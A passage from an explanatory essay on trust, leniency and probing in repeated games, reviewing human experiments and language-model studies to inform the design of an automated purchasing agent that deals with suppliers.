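| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative reciprocity (tolerance 1) | 2.99 | 2.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperating | 2.99 | 2.89 | 5 | 0 |

Cumulative reciprocity achieves nearly the same results as unconditional cooperation without the same exposure to exploitation. In Li and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, where strategies that earned more became more common, it started with 0.1 percent of the population and replaced six of nine established strategies, including tit-for-tat and its generous and contrite versions. It could displace win-stay lose-shift only if it started with at least 37 to 49 percent of the population, depending on the error rate. It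 also failed to spread among players who nearly always cooperated, because its caution gave it no advantage there.

The best strategy in these simulations depended on the payoffs. Li and colleagues let cumulative reciprocity compete with 14,641 strategies based only on the previous round, and varied the reward for mutual cooperation. Cumulative reciprocity was the most common strategy when the reward was below about 3.6 (the usual value is 3), and win-stay lose-shift was the most common when it was above about 3.7. Generous strategies prevailed only between those values.

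Two good strategies can also score poorly against each other. When a cumulative reciprocator plays against win-stay lose-shift and errors occur, all four outcomes become equally common, so both players average 2.25 points per round, as in the tit-for-tat feud.

Li and colleagues also had 86 people play at least 20 rounds with a 10 percent error rate. Cumulative reciprocity with a tolerance of 3 correctly predicted all 20 decisions for a substantial number of them, which none of seven rival strategies did. But the screen showed a running total of each player's cooperative moves, which may have encouraged people to think in terms of a balance.

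The purchasing agent could measure its balance with each supplier in money. It would keep trading while the value of undelivered goods stayed below a limit, and a refund or free replacement would reduce the balance. The limit is also the most a dishonest supplier can take, provided that the agent counts prepaid orders still in transit and the supplier can't return under another name with a clean account.

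### What worked for people

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people respond to defections that might be accidents. The 384 participants recruited at Harvard played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated gave up something to give their partner a larger benefit. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner. In the main sessions, the software reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

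The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost, depending on the session. At the highest ratio, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and sessions with no errors. They estimated which strategies people were using in their last four games and simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix of players. Tit-for-two-tats in the table means retaliating only after two defections in a row, and patient permanent retaliation means giving up for good after three consecutive rounds in which either player defected. The figures are expected points per game:

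| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 × cost | 2 × cost | 2.5 × cost | 4 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Permanent retaliation | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Patient permanent retaliation | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |
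| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

In each of the three right-hand columns, the most profitable strategy that people used was a lenient one. At the highest ratio, tit-for-two-tats earned 41 percent more than constant defection and 24 percent more than permanent retaliation. It earned only 2 percent more than plain tit-for-tat, probably because the games averaged about eight rounds, too few for back-and-forth retaliation to reduce earnings much.

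Leniency failed in the first column, where constant defection earned the most and was the most common strategy, because cooperation was not an equilibrium there. Cooperation is an equilibrium if two players can both start by cooperating, under some rule for punishing defections, and neither can gain by departing from that rule. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium.

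Suppose that both players cooperate until either defects and then defect for good. When the benefit of cooperation is 1.5 times the cost, a player who secretly defects gains 1.5 points immediately and loses only 1.3 future points on average, so defecting is worthwhile. The loss is small because cooperation is worth only 0.75 points a round more than mutual defection, and an accident will probably end it soon anyway. When the benefit is twice the cost, the immediate gain is still 1.5 points but the future loss is 2.6, so defecting leaves the player worse off.

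A designer can do the same calculation for a real counterpart by estimating what the counterpart would gain by cheating once, how likely the agent is to notice, and how much future business would be at risk. If the gain exceeds the expected loss, leniency makes cheating more attractive, and the agent should ask for payment on delivery or trade elsewhere. Frequent accidents make leniency harder to justify, because they shorten cooperation and so leave a cheat with less to lose.

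The participants adapted fairly well to errors. In the sessions where cooperation was an equilibrium and one move in eight went wrong, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when there were no errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Once they had retaliated, they forgave less readily, returning to cooperation in only 18 to 33 percent of the next rounds.

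At the three higher ratios, between 9 and 16 percent of participants defected in more than 85 percent of their rounds, although this earned less than cooperating. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these people hardly ever tried cooperating and so had no chance to learn that it earned more.

The lenient strategies also had a weakness that nobody in the experiment exploited. A counterpart that defects every other round never triggers tit-for-two-tats. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it averages 4 points a round and the lenient player averages 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that defecting first and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used at the two highest ratios. People may have missed this because they played only about 11 partners each. A program that negotiates with thousands of copies of the same purchasing agent could find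 it by trial and error, so an agent should avoid allowing a fixed number of unpunished defections. Forgiving at random or demanding evidence is harder to exploit.

### Letting the estimate set the response

All these strategies react to moves, regardless of what the player believes about the counterpart. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose response depends on what kind of counterpart it believes it has. The agent estimates the probability that the counterpart follows the same rule, multiplies the counterpart's payoff by that probability, and adds the result to its own payoff. If it can give up 1 point so that the counterpart gains 3, it does so when the probability is above 1/3. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the agent begins by cooperating.

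The agent then updates the probability after each move, considering what the counterpart had reason to believe at the time. If a counterpart refuses to help just after the agent has refused, the agent treats this as possible retaliation by someone like itself. If the agent had just helped, the same refusal suggests that the counterpart is selfish.

In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defectors prevailed over the classic strategies except at the lowest error rates. Adding the new agent made cooperation possible at much higher error rates. In a more varied set of nine-round games, the agent did better than selfish players when fewer than about 30 percent of moves went wrong.

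The agent coped less well when players misread one another's moves. When players met only once and learned about one another by watching, selfish players won once observers misread 7.5 percent of moves. Each observer assumed that the others had seen the same thing, so their beliefs diverged without their knowing it. The agent also had an advantage that a purchasing agent won't have, because its list of possible types included every kind of player in the simulation. And since it retaliates only when its opinion of a counterpart falls, it does little to deter a trusted counterpart from becoming careless.

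### Language models' strategies under noise

Two studies from 2026 tested how well strategies written by language models survive errors. In the first, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The models then turned their strategies into code.

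The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10 percent chance of error on each move. Zúñiga Bolívar used the results to simulate a population of 12 players, four of each attitude, in which successful players multiplied until one attitude took over. Each simulation ran 500 times. If attitude made no difference, each one would take over in a third of the runs.

Without errors, the aggressive players won about 13 percent of runs on average, ranging from 2 to 27 percent depending on the model and prompt. With errors, their share rose in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, to an average of about 29 percent. Errors therefore removed most of the disadvantage of being aggressive but seldom made it an advantage. Cooperative players still won most often in seven of the twelve combinations, and aggressive players in three.

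Noise changed which kind of strategy earned more, because errors disrupt cooperation between two cooperative players but do little harm to players who weren't cooperating anyway. This doesn't mean that noise made the models more hostile, since the prompts determined how many strategies of each kind there were.

The same model had written the strategies and the code, so a poor result might have reflected poor programming. In a follow-up, *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for strategies from four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1). Aggressive players again won more often when errors were added, in all twelve combinations. Their average share rose from about 13 to 35 percent. The largest increase, from 1 to 44 percent, was for Qwen3-Max with the direct prompt. The four models had written separate strategies for the games with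 errors, so warning them about errors was not enough to solve the problem.

Both studies tested fixed programs, and newer models may write better ones. A purchasing agent usually decides each move as it comes, and the evidence on how models behave when they do this is mixed. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played against 240 established strategies and did about as well as the best of them. The models didn't defect first, retaliated when provoked and were generous afterwards.

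Tirapongprasert and colleagues found harsher behaviour in Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model, in games with a 10 percent error rate. They compared the model's intended moves with a library of known strategies. When neutral players couldn't communicate, their play most resembled versions of tit-for-tat that punish each defection more than once. When they could explain a defection in messages, their play was closer to the forgiving versions.

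In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) estimated how much weight agents built on Google's Gemini Pro gave to the group's total payoff in games about sharing network capacity and setting production levels. The weight fell almost to zero as soon as a counterpart stopped cooperating, despite their earlier cooperation. In the researchers' model of this behaviour, the drop depends only on the latest round, so the weight recovers once the counterpart cooperates again. This is close to tit-for-tat and would probably lead to the same feuds if errors occurred, but the researchers didn't test that. One of their prompts also told the agents to punish exploitation, so the reaction was not entirely spontaneous.

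Because retaliation varies this much between models and prompts, a company that leaves it to the model's judgement can't be sure which strategy its agent will follow. As with the trust estimate, it is safer to let ordinary code set how many orders the agent refuses after a failure and make any random draws the strategy needs.

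## Testing whether distrust is still warranted

When a purchasing agent stops paying a supplier in advance, it also stops finding out whether the supplier would have delivered. If the agent overestimates a supplier's reliability, it keeps ordering and losses soon correct the estimate, but nothing corrects an estimate that is too low. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) uses this difference to explain why bad first impressions outlast good ones. People avoid those they dislike, so they seldom see anything that would change their minds unless circumstances keep bringing them together.

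### How a careful learner becomes too suspicious

Suppose an agent starts every new supplier at the 85 percent base rate, entered as Beta(1.7, 0.3), keeps a plain count of deliveries and failures, and pays in advance while its estimate is at least 0.67. It is certain to eventually drop a supplier that delivers only half the time, but it also has a 14 percent chance of eventually dropping one that delivers nine times in ten. In 10 of those 14 cases the first order fails, and in the rest a bad run comes later. The agent never takes any of these suppliers back. A designer who checked the agent's estimates only for current suppliers would miss these mistakes, because they all involve suppliers it no longer uses.

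An agent can become too pessimistic about a counterpart even if it only reduces their dealings. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a source with a true mean of zero. If the two average more than zero, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. With a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14, and 59 percent of learners finish below zero. An initial average of +1 falls to about 0.17 after ten more payoffs that average zero, while an initial average of −1 rises only to −0.67 after one more payoff of zero. A buyer that orders less from a supplier it doubts therefore has a milder form of the bias it would have if it stopped ordering.

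Bayes' rule removes only part of the excess pessimism. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are right on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic. In his examples, half the sources are worse than average, yet 53 to 58 percent of the learners believe theirs is. The pessimists are less confident in their belief because they have seen less. This suggests that an agent has far more reason to retest a low estimate based on two orders than one based on thirty.

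### People who learn only when they trust

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested whether one-sided feedback keeps people suspicious in *Why So Cynical?*. According to *The Trust Gap*, a summary of the experiment, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to hand each one €7.50. If they did, the money grew to €30, and the stranger could share half of it. One group learned what every stranger had decided, another learned only about the strangers they had trusted, and a third received no feedback.

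Participants thought that 52 percent of the strangers would share, when 80 percent actually did. Trusting is worthwhile in this game if the chance of sharing is above 50 percent, so participants saw it as barely worthwhile. It actually returned an average of €12 for €7.50. Participants remained too pessimistic even when they were paid for accurate estimates. Full feedback raised the average estimate to 71 percent, and participants in that group trusted 70.1 percent of the time.

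People with one-sided feedback or no feedback remained more cynical than those with full feedback. So the experiment shows that one-sided feedback fails to correct pessimism, not that it causes pessimism. Even with full feedback, people's estimates of others' trustworthiness stayed 9 points too low. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another possible cause of this pessimism, that people underestimate others to avoid serious mistakes.

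People partly escape this trap because they often trust against their own expectations. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer) describes two earlier studies in which participants put the chance of an honest partner at 45 and 59 percent on average. Judging by the odds they demanded in a lottery, only 30 percent should have trusted their partner, but 64 and 56 percent did. By trusting anyway, people keep collecting evidence. An agent that trusts only when its estimate of a counterparty's honesty exceeds a threshold won't do this unless its designer builds it in.

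Trust can recover when the two parties keep dealing with each other. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, participants kept playing with a partner who at first returned little, and they invested more when the partner began returning a medium share.

### Language models settle too early

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, 50 times in a row. One peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model saw both records before each choice, and the prompt reminded it that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try. In 30 runs each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and stay with it. In a later experiment with four different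 models, GPT-5 made 294 of its 297 requests to the same peer, so it can hardly have known whether the others were better.

All three models are now old, and getting sums wrong is different from cheating. But newer training methods won't necessarily solve the problem. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards on repeated choices permanently abandoned the best option more often than the same model did before training. *Failing to Explore* (2026) also found too little exploration in three interactive tasks, though running several attempts in parallel and periodically summarising progress both helped.

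Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard algorithm, which picks the peer with the highest value of

success rate + √(log t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the agent has tried that peer. The second term grows slowly for a neglected peer until the agent tries it again. With peers that were right 60 and 40 percent of the time, Qwen ended up mostly using the worse one in 50 percent of runs when it had only the reminder. Putting the formula in the prompt reduced this to 23 percent, and giving the model scores from a calculator reduced it to zero. The model could follow the scores but couldn't reliably compute them, which is one more reason to leave the arithmetic to ordinary code.

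A buyer can use the formula to decide when to try a bad supplier again. Suppose one supplier delivers nine times in ten and another has taken payment twice without delivering. The formula gives the bad supplier its third order after about 26 orders in all. If it keeps failing, it gets a fourth after about 60 and a fifth after about 126. The growing gaps are sensible, but the formula doesn't account for the cost of a failed order or how many more orders the buyer will place.

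### When a probe pays

A probe is a small act of trust that an agent makes partly to learn how the counterpart will behave. In the 10-unit game, let q be the probability that a distrusted supplier is in fact reliable and always returns 15. Otherwise it never returns anything. If the agent sends 10 units as a test, it gains 5 with probability q and loses 10 with probability 1 − q. A reliable supplier then earns it 5 more on each of the n orders that remain, and an unreliable one gets no more orders. The probe pays if

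5q − 10(1 − q) + 5qn > 0, or n > 2/q − 3.

If the agent sends only x units but later orders are still for 10, the possible loss and the immediate gain shrink in proportion, and the condition becomes n > (x/10)(2/q − 3).

| Chance that the supplier is reliable | Later orders needed, 10-unit probe | Later orders needed, 1-unit probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 1 | more than 0.1 |
| 0.3 | more than 3.7 | more than 0.4 |
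| 0.1 | more than 17 | more than 1.7 |
| 0.03 | more than 63.7 | more than 6.4 |

An estimate of 0.5 is well below the trust threshold, but the agent should still try the supplier when two more orders will follow. Many refusals that seem prudent when each round is considered alone are therefore mistakes in a longer relationship.

So far we have assumed that an agent that doesn't test a supplier keeps its 10 units. Testing is less worthwhile if the agent can already buy from a good supplier. If that supplier returns 14 units on average, a reliable newcomer adds only 1 unit per order, and at q = 0.5 a 10-unit probe is worthwhile only if more than 13 orders follow, instead of more than 1. An agent with good suppliers therefore loses little by wrongly distrusting a few others.

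A single probe is also weaker evidence when honest suppliers sometimes fail and exploiters sometimes deliver. In the earlier example with two types of counterpart, two defections in a row from a new supplier left a 77 percent chance that it was an exploiter. If the supplier then delivers once, the trust estimate rises only to 0.60, still short of 0.67. A second delivery raises it to 0.80. The agent should therefore plan for at least two probes here, and it shouldn't treat one failed probe as conclusive.

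Small probes can mislead an agent because some counterparts behave well only while stakes are small. Suppose the supplier has a 10 percent chance of being reliable, and half of all unreliable suppliers would still fill a 1-unit order. A successful probe then raises the 10 percent only to 18 percent. The next round alone would justify a full order only if fewer than 6 percent of unreliable suppliers would fill the small one. The probe is still useful, because at 18 percent a full-size test is worthwhile with more than 8 orders remaining, down from more than 17 before the probe. An agent can therefore work up to its normal order in steps, as long as it treats the first large order as another test.

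### Whether over-trust is sometimes necessary

Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, argue that agents sometimes have to trust more than the evidence supports. Two players stuck in mutual defection see new evidence of each other's untrustworthiness in every round. If both trust only as far as that evidence allows, neither will ever cooperate again. Some pairs do escape, but only when one player takes a risk that the record doesn't justify.

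To look for such behaviour, Collins and Juvina recruited 44 people online for 120 rounds of a trust game with three partners. In each round the participant divided 40 points among the partners and themselves, and any points a partner accepted quadrupled. The partners followed scripts, although half the participants thought the partners were human. One partner was available in every round, another about every third round and the last about every sixth. Until round 70, each partner returned three times what the participant had sent (75 percent of the quadrupled points). After that, each returned on average exactly what the participant had sent.

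In the first part of the game, participants sent more and more to the partner who was always available and less to the other two, although all three were equally generous. When the returns fell, participants sharply cut what they sent to their favourite and briefly sent more to the others. Collins and Juvina interpret this as an attempt to build new relationships with partners the participants had trusted less.

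The evidence for that is weak. Collins and Juvina excluded 11 of the 44 participants, partly because their choices looked erratic on a graph. They concede in a footnote that the increase was too small and brief for the main statistical analysis to detect. The increase also has a simpler explanation. It came within three rounds, before many participants could have seen the less available partners return less. Participants had last seen these partners return three times their money, so the partners' record was reason enough to switch to them. And because the partners followed scripts, they couldn't respond to renewed trust, so the experiment couldn't show that over-trust repairs anything.

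The theoretical argument is better, but it doesn't require a mistaken estimate. Suppose two players are both defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and getting 1 point each. If one cooperates twice in a row and the other copies its last move, they get 3 points each from the second round on. If the other doesn't respond, the first player loses 2 points. If the other copies with probability q, the first player gains on average when more than 1/q − 1/2 rounds remain after the first offer. At q = 0.1, that means at least 10 rounds. A player can therefore be right to cooperate even when it is quite sure that the other will defect next time, because the gain depends on how the other would respond. An agent needs to be allowed to cooperate occasionally when its trust is below the threshold for a single round, but it doesn't need to inflate its trust estimate, which could also lead it to stake too much.

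### Rules for reopening a relationship

The simplest rule is to probe distrusted suppliers on a schedule, with the frequency based on how quickly suppliers change. If a bad supplier has a 5 percent chance of becoming reliable in any quarter, and the buyer expects 20 orders after the probe, a 10-unit probe is worthwhile once two quarters have passed since the last failure. A 1-unit probe is worthwhile every quarter. The agent should vary the timing and make the probe look like an ordinary small order, since a supplier that recognises it can behave well for that order alone.

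The forgetting factors described earlier give agents a second chance automatically by moving estimates back towards their starting value, but only if old evidence decays with time rather than with each new interaction. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which each new reputation score is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest outcome. A trader that starts at 1 and defects four times drops to 0.66. If every buyer then refused to deal with anyone below 0.67, the trader's score would stay at 0.66 because there would be no new outcomes to change it.

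If distrust decays with time, the wait before an agent trusts a supplier again hardly depends on the size of the offence. An agent that starts from Beta(1.7, 0.3) and halves its counts every quarter waits just under two quarters before trusting a supplier that took two payments without delivering, and just under four for one that took eight. In both cases it then places a full order without having learned anything new about the supplier. It seems better to use decay only to set when a supplier gets another chance, and to limit that chance to a small order.

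Evidence from third parties comes closest to the full feedback that made Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants less cynical, because the agent learns how the supplier behaves without risking money. It fails when every buyer is avoiding the supplier, because none of them has new evidence to share. Denrell notes that bad product reviews last longer than good ones because they deter customers who might have written better reviews. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) recommends fair second chances and limits on false accusations to keep bad reputations from becoming permanent in groups. It also warns that current language models are too forgiving when they judge reputations and so can't reliably prevent exploitation. A buyer should therefore ask other firms for dated records of deliveries and failures, not for their agents' opinions.

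A buyer can also keep observing a supplier by changing the terms. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) found that after a teammate failed, models that paid to check its work partly relaxed their checks as it proved reliable. The purchasing agent can do something similar by paying on delivery. This shows whether the supplier can deliver on time, which is enough if the original problem was a shortage of steel. It shows much less about honesty, because a dishonest supplier would also deliver if that were the only way to get paid.

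The last option is to start fresh after a verified change, for instance when a company register shows a new owner. The agent then discards the old record and returns to the base rate. To be consistent, it must do the same with a good record, since eight deliveries under the old owner are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

A promise or an apology doesn't count as verification. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told language models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let them apologise and then asked for their next move. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73 percent of the time if it had apologised and 41 percent if it hadn't. But after mutual defection, Mistral Large 3 cooperated 49 percent of the time if it had apologised and 94 percent if it hadn't. A buyer that doesn't know which model its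 supplier uses can't tell whether an apology means cooperation is more or less likely.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also let the models offer compensation by taking on part of the other side's penalty. After a one-sided defection, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral. The compensation was only a number in the prompt, and the game ended after one more move, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting change or payments of real money.

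If fresh starts are too easy to get, they invite abuse. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) divides a cheat's loss into the future value of the reputation it destroys and the cost of getting back into business, and argues that a quick return weakens deterrence. In the 10-unit game, a supplier that keeps all 30 units and later refunds the 10-unit stake ends up 5 units better off than if it had been honest. To be readmitted, it should have to pay at least the 15 units it owed.

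### When to exclude a supplier for good

A low trust estimate alone seldom justifies a permanent ban, since a 1-unit probe costs so little. A ban makes sense when even a small probe could do serious harm, for example if the supplier would need access to the manufacturer's designs. It also makes sense when good alternatives exist and too few orders remain for a probe to be worthwhile, although the agent can then stop buying without a formal rule.

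The other reason is deterrence. If each order has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, a permanent ban costs a cheating supplier 135 units in lost future business. That is enough to deter a supplier who would gain 15 by cheating, even if the buyer catches only one cheat in eight. Refusing two orders costs the supplier 25.7 units, which deters cheating only if the buyer catches at least 59 percent of cheats. Permanent exclusion therefore suits frauds that are hard to detect but unmistakable once found, such as a forged repair invoice. Honest suppliers almost never forge invoices, so the buyer runs little risk of banning one by mistake. A permanent ban for missed deliveries would bring back the learning trap, because honest suppliers often miss deliveries too.

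A ban also has to apply to the people who control the supplier, because a cheat can come back under another name. Otherwise the ban mainly shuts out honest firms that kept their names after the buyer banned them by mistake.

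## Choosing how much history a language model sees

A language model's trust in a supplier can depend on how past orders are described to it, whereas a formula gives the same estimate however the buyer stores its records (0.82 for eight successful deliveries and one failure). Each time the purchasing agent has to make a decision, its software assembles a prompt containing the instructions, some account of past orders and the supplier's latest message. The model has no other information about that supplier, so someone has to choose how many past orders to include and how to describe them. The number of past rounds the model can see is its history window.

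How much history the model sees matters even if ordinary code keeps the counts and compares them with the trust threshold, because the model still judges excuses, negotiates terms and writes to the supplier. It may also ignore a score in its prompt, as Gemini often did in Sarker and colleagues' experiment.

### Longer records and less cooperation

Researchers often set the history window for convenience. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, gives models the ten most recent rounds of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the window matters by varying it from 0 to 80 rounds while copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. They used four games and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompt told players that each round had a 99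 percent chance of being followed by another and that they should maximise their long-run payoff. Players wrote out their reasoning before each move. The researchers ran every combination of model, game and window three times.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each decided whether to put a point into a pool, which grew by half and was split equally among them. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. Both received the lower number in points, but the player who named it got 2 extra and the other lost 2.

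Unlike in Berg and colleagues' version of the trust game, both players moved at once. Each got 10 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. One player, in the supplier's position, could get 20 by defecting against a cooperative partner, who then got nothing. The other, more like the buyer, got only 6 by defecting against a cooperative partner, so it did better by cooperating when the partner's chance of cooperating was above one-half. Cooperation should have been easy to sustain, since a supplier who defected gained 10 points once and risked losing 6 in each of about 99 later rounds.

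The table gives the percentage of moves in the trust game that were cooperative:

| Model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.6 | 38.7 | 45.0 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
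| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

Most models almost never cooperated when they saw no history, because a player that can't see the past can't reward or punish anyone for it. Showing them one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but showing more than that mostly lowered it. Gemma's cooperation fell from 51.2 percent with two rounds to 9.5 percent with 80, and its average payoff fell from 8.59 points a round to 5.19.

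Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as declining, but the declines vary widely in size. When the window grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation in the trust game fell by 3 percentage points for Mistral and 85 for GPT-OSS-120B. Yet GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever it had any history, so a designer can't assume that a result from one game holds in another. Three runs are also few for results this variable. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in the public goods game averaged 45.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

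The defections came from the models' own choices, which are partly random. Nobody told any player to defect, and the software didn't reverse any moves. A longer window keeps each defection in the history a model sees for more rounds. If a counterpart defects by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, a two-round window contains at least one defection about 2 percent of the time, and an 80-round window does about 55 percent of the time.

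The players' written reasoning gives some idea of what happened. With two rounds visible, one Gemma player decided to cooperate to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds visible, another noted that its partner always defected and saw no reason to change. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B player with a window of 20 rounds resolved to cooperate only after both others had cooperated in the same round, but if all three players followed that rule, none would cooperate first.

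### What in the record causes the decline

Long prompts can confuse language models, so the length of the record might have caused the low cooperation. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the record in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the latest two rounds were genuine, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rose from 2.2 to 87.9 percent and Gemma's from 9.5 to 84.0 percent, while Mistral's rose only from 34.8 to 45.4 percent. With 40 genuine rounds, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation fell back to 11.6 percent. The record's content therefore mattered much more than its length.

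Llama-4-Scout and Gemma also cooperated far more with the invented record than with a plain two-round window, where their cooperation rates were 45.0 and 51.2 percent. Both versions contained the same amount of genuine evidence. The models treated the invented rounds as evidence that the partner was reliable, so those rounds did more than hide old defections.

Another experiment paired a player that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory player cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Liu and colleagues describe the long-memory player as destroying trust. But the short-memory player didn't benefit. With Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated in 32.3 percent of rounds and its partner in 4.2 percent, so it must have cooperated against a defector in at least 28 percent of rounds. Each time, it earned less than it would have by defecting.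 The short-memory player always had the same role, and the two roles have different payoffs, which may explain part of the gap in cooperation.

Results in the public goods game were less consistent. When one GPT-OSS-20B player with a short window joined two with long windows, the short-window player cooperated 37.7 percent of the time and the other two 5.0 percent. With Llama-4-Scout, the same mixture cooperated in 90.1 percent of moves, compared with 45.8 percent when all three had long windows. One forgiving player may have been enough to keep the group cooperating.

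Liu and colleagues then told the models to give only their move, without written reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game with 80 rounds visible rose from 6.9 to 100 percent. This was the most extreme case, but across the 28 combinations with 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model more room to list past defections and justify retaliation. But removing it doesn't reliably produce cooperation. Without reasoning, Gemma almost never cooperated in the trust game with 80 rounds visible and never did in the public goods game. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 90.6 to 1.6 percent as the window grew from two rounds to 80.

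To test the last explanation, that long records draw a model's attention away from the future, the researchers counted words in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking words such as "future" or "reputation" made up about half of the counted words in the combinations where cooperation held up, and about a third in those where it declined. The word lists are crude. For example, "consistently" counts as a sign of dwelling on the past, even if the model wrote that its partner had consistently cooperated. A model that is about to defect will also write less about mutual benefit, so the words may reflect the decision instead of causing it.

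To investigate the cause more directly, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game, from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game, and from 16.6 to 95.9 percent in the traveller's dilemma. They selected the examples for their reasoning rather than the final move, but 98 percent ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to reason ahead or simply to cooperate. A few rounds against a player that always defects would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

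### Why more cooperation may not mean better judgement

No experiment in *The Memory Curse* included a player designed to exploit the others. Every agent played copies of the same model, and more cooperation is nearly always better against a copy whose goal is a high long-run payoff. A purchasing agent can't assume the same about its suppliers, because some of them may try to exploit it.

Much of the distrust was also accurate. With 80 rounds visible, a Gemma player faced a partner that cooperated in about a tenth of rounds, far below the half needed to justify cooperating in a single round. The player was right to expect little cooperation, but neither player did anything to change the other's behavior. In a pair like this, one agent needs to try cooperating occasionally to see how the other responds, which it can do with its full history still visible.

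A falsified record would be dangerous in trade. Suppose a buyer's software always shows the agent 78 invented deliveries and the two latest genuine orders. If the supplier never delivers again, the plain count is 79/82, or 0.96, after two failures and stays there, so the agent keeps paying in advance and the supplier takes 10 units on every order.

A very short window has a milder version of this weakness, even if the record is accurate. Suppose a buyer agent sees only the last two rounds of the 10-unit game and refuses to pay if either contains a failure. Against a supplier that always keeps the money, it pays once, refuses twice and then pays again because it can no longer see the failure. It averages 6.7 units a round, compared with 10 if it never dealt with this supplier. The same two-round window produced a lot of cooperation between copies, but here the buyer would keep losing money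 for as long as the supplier stayed in business.

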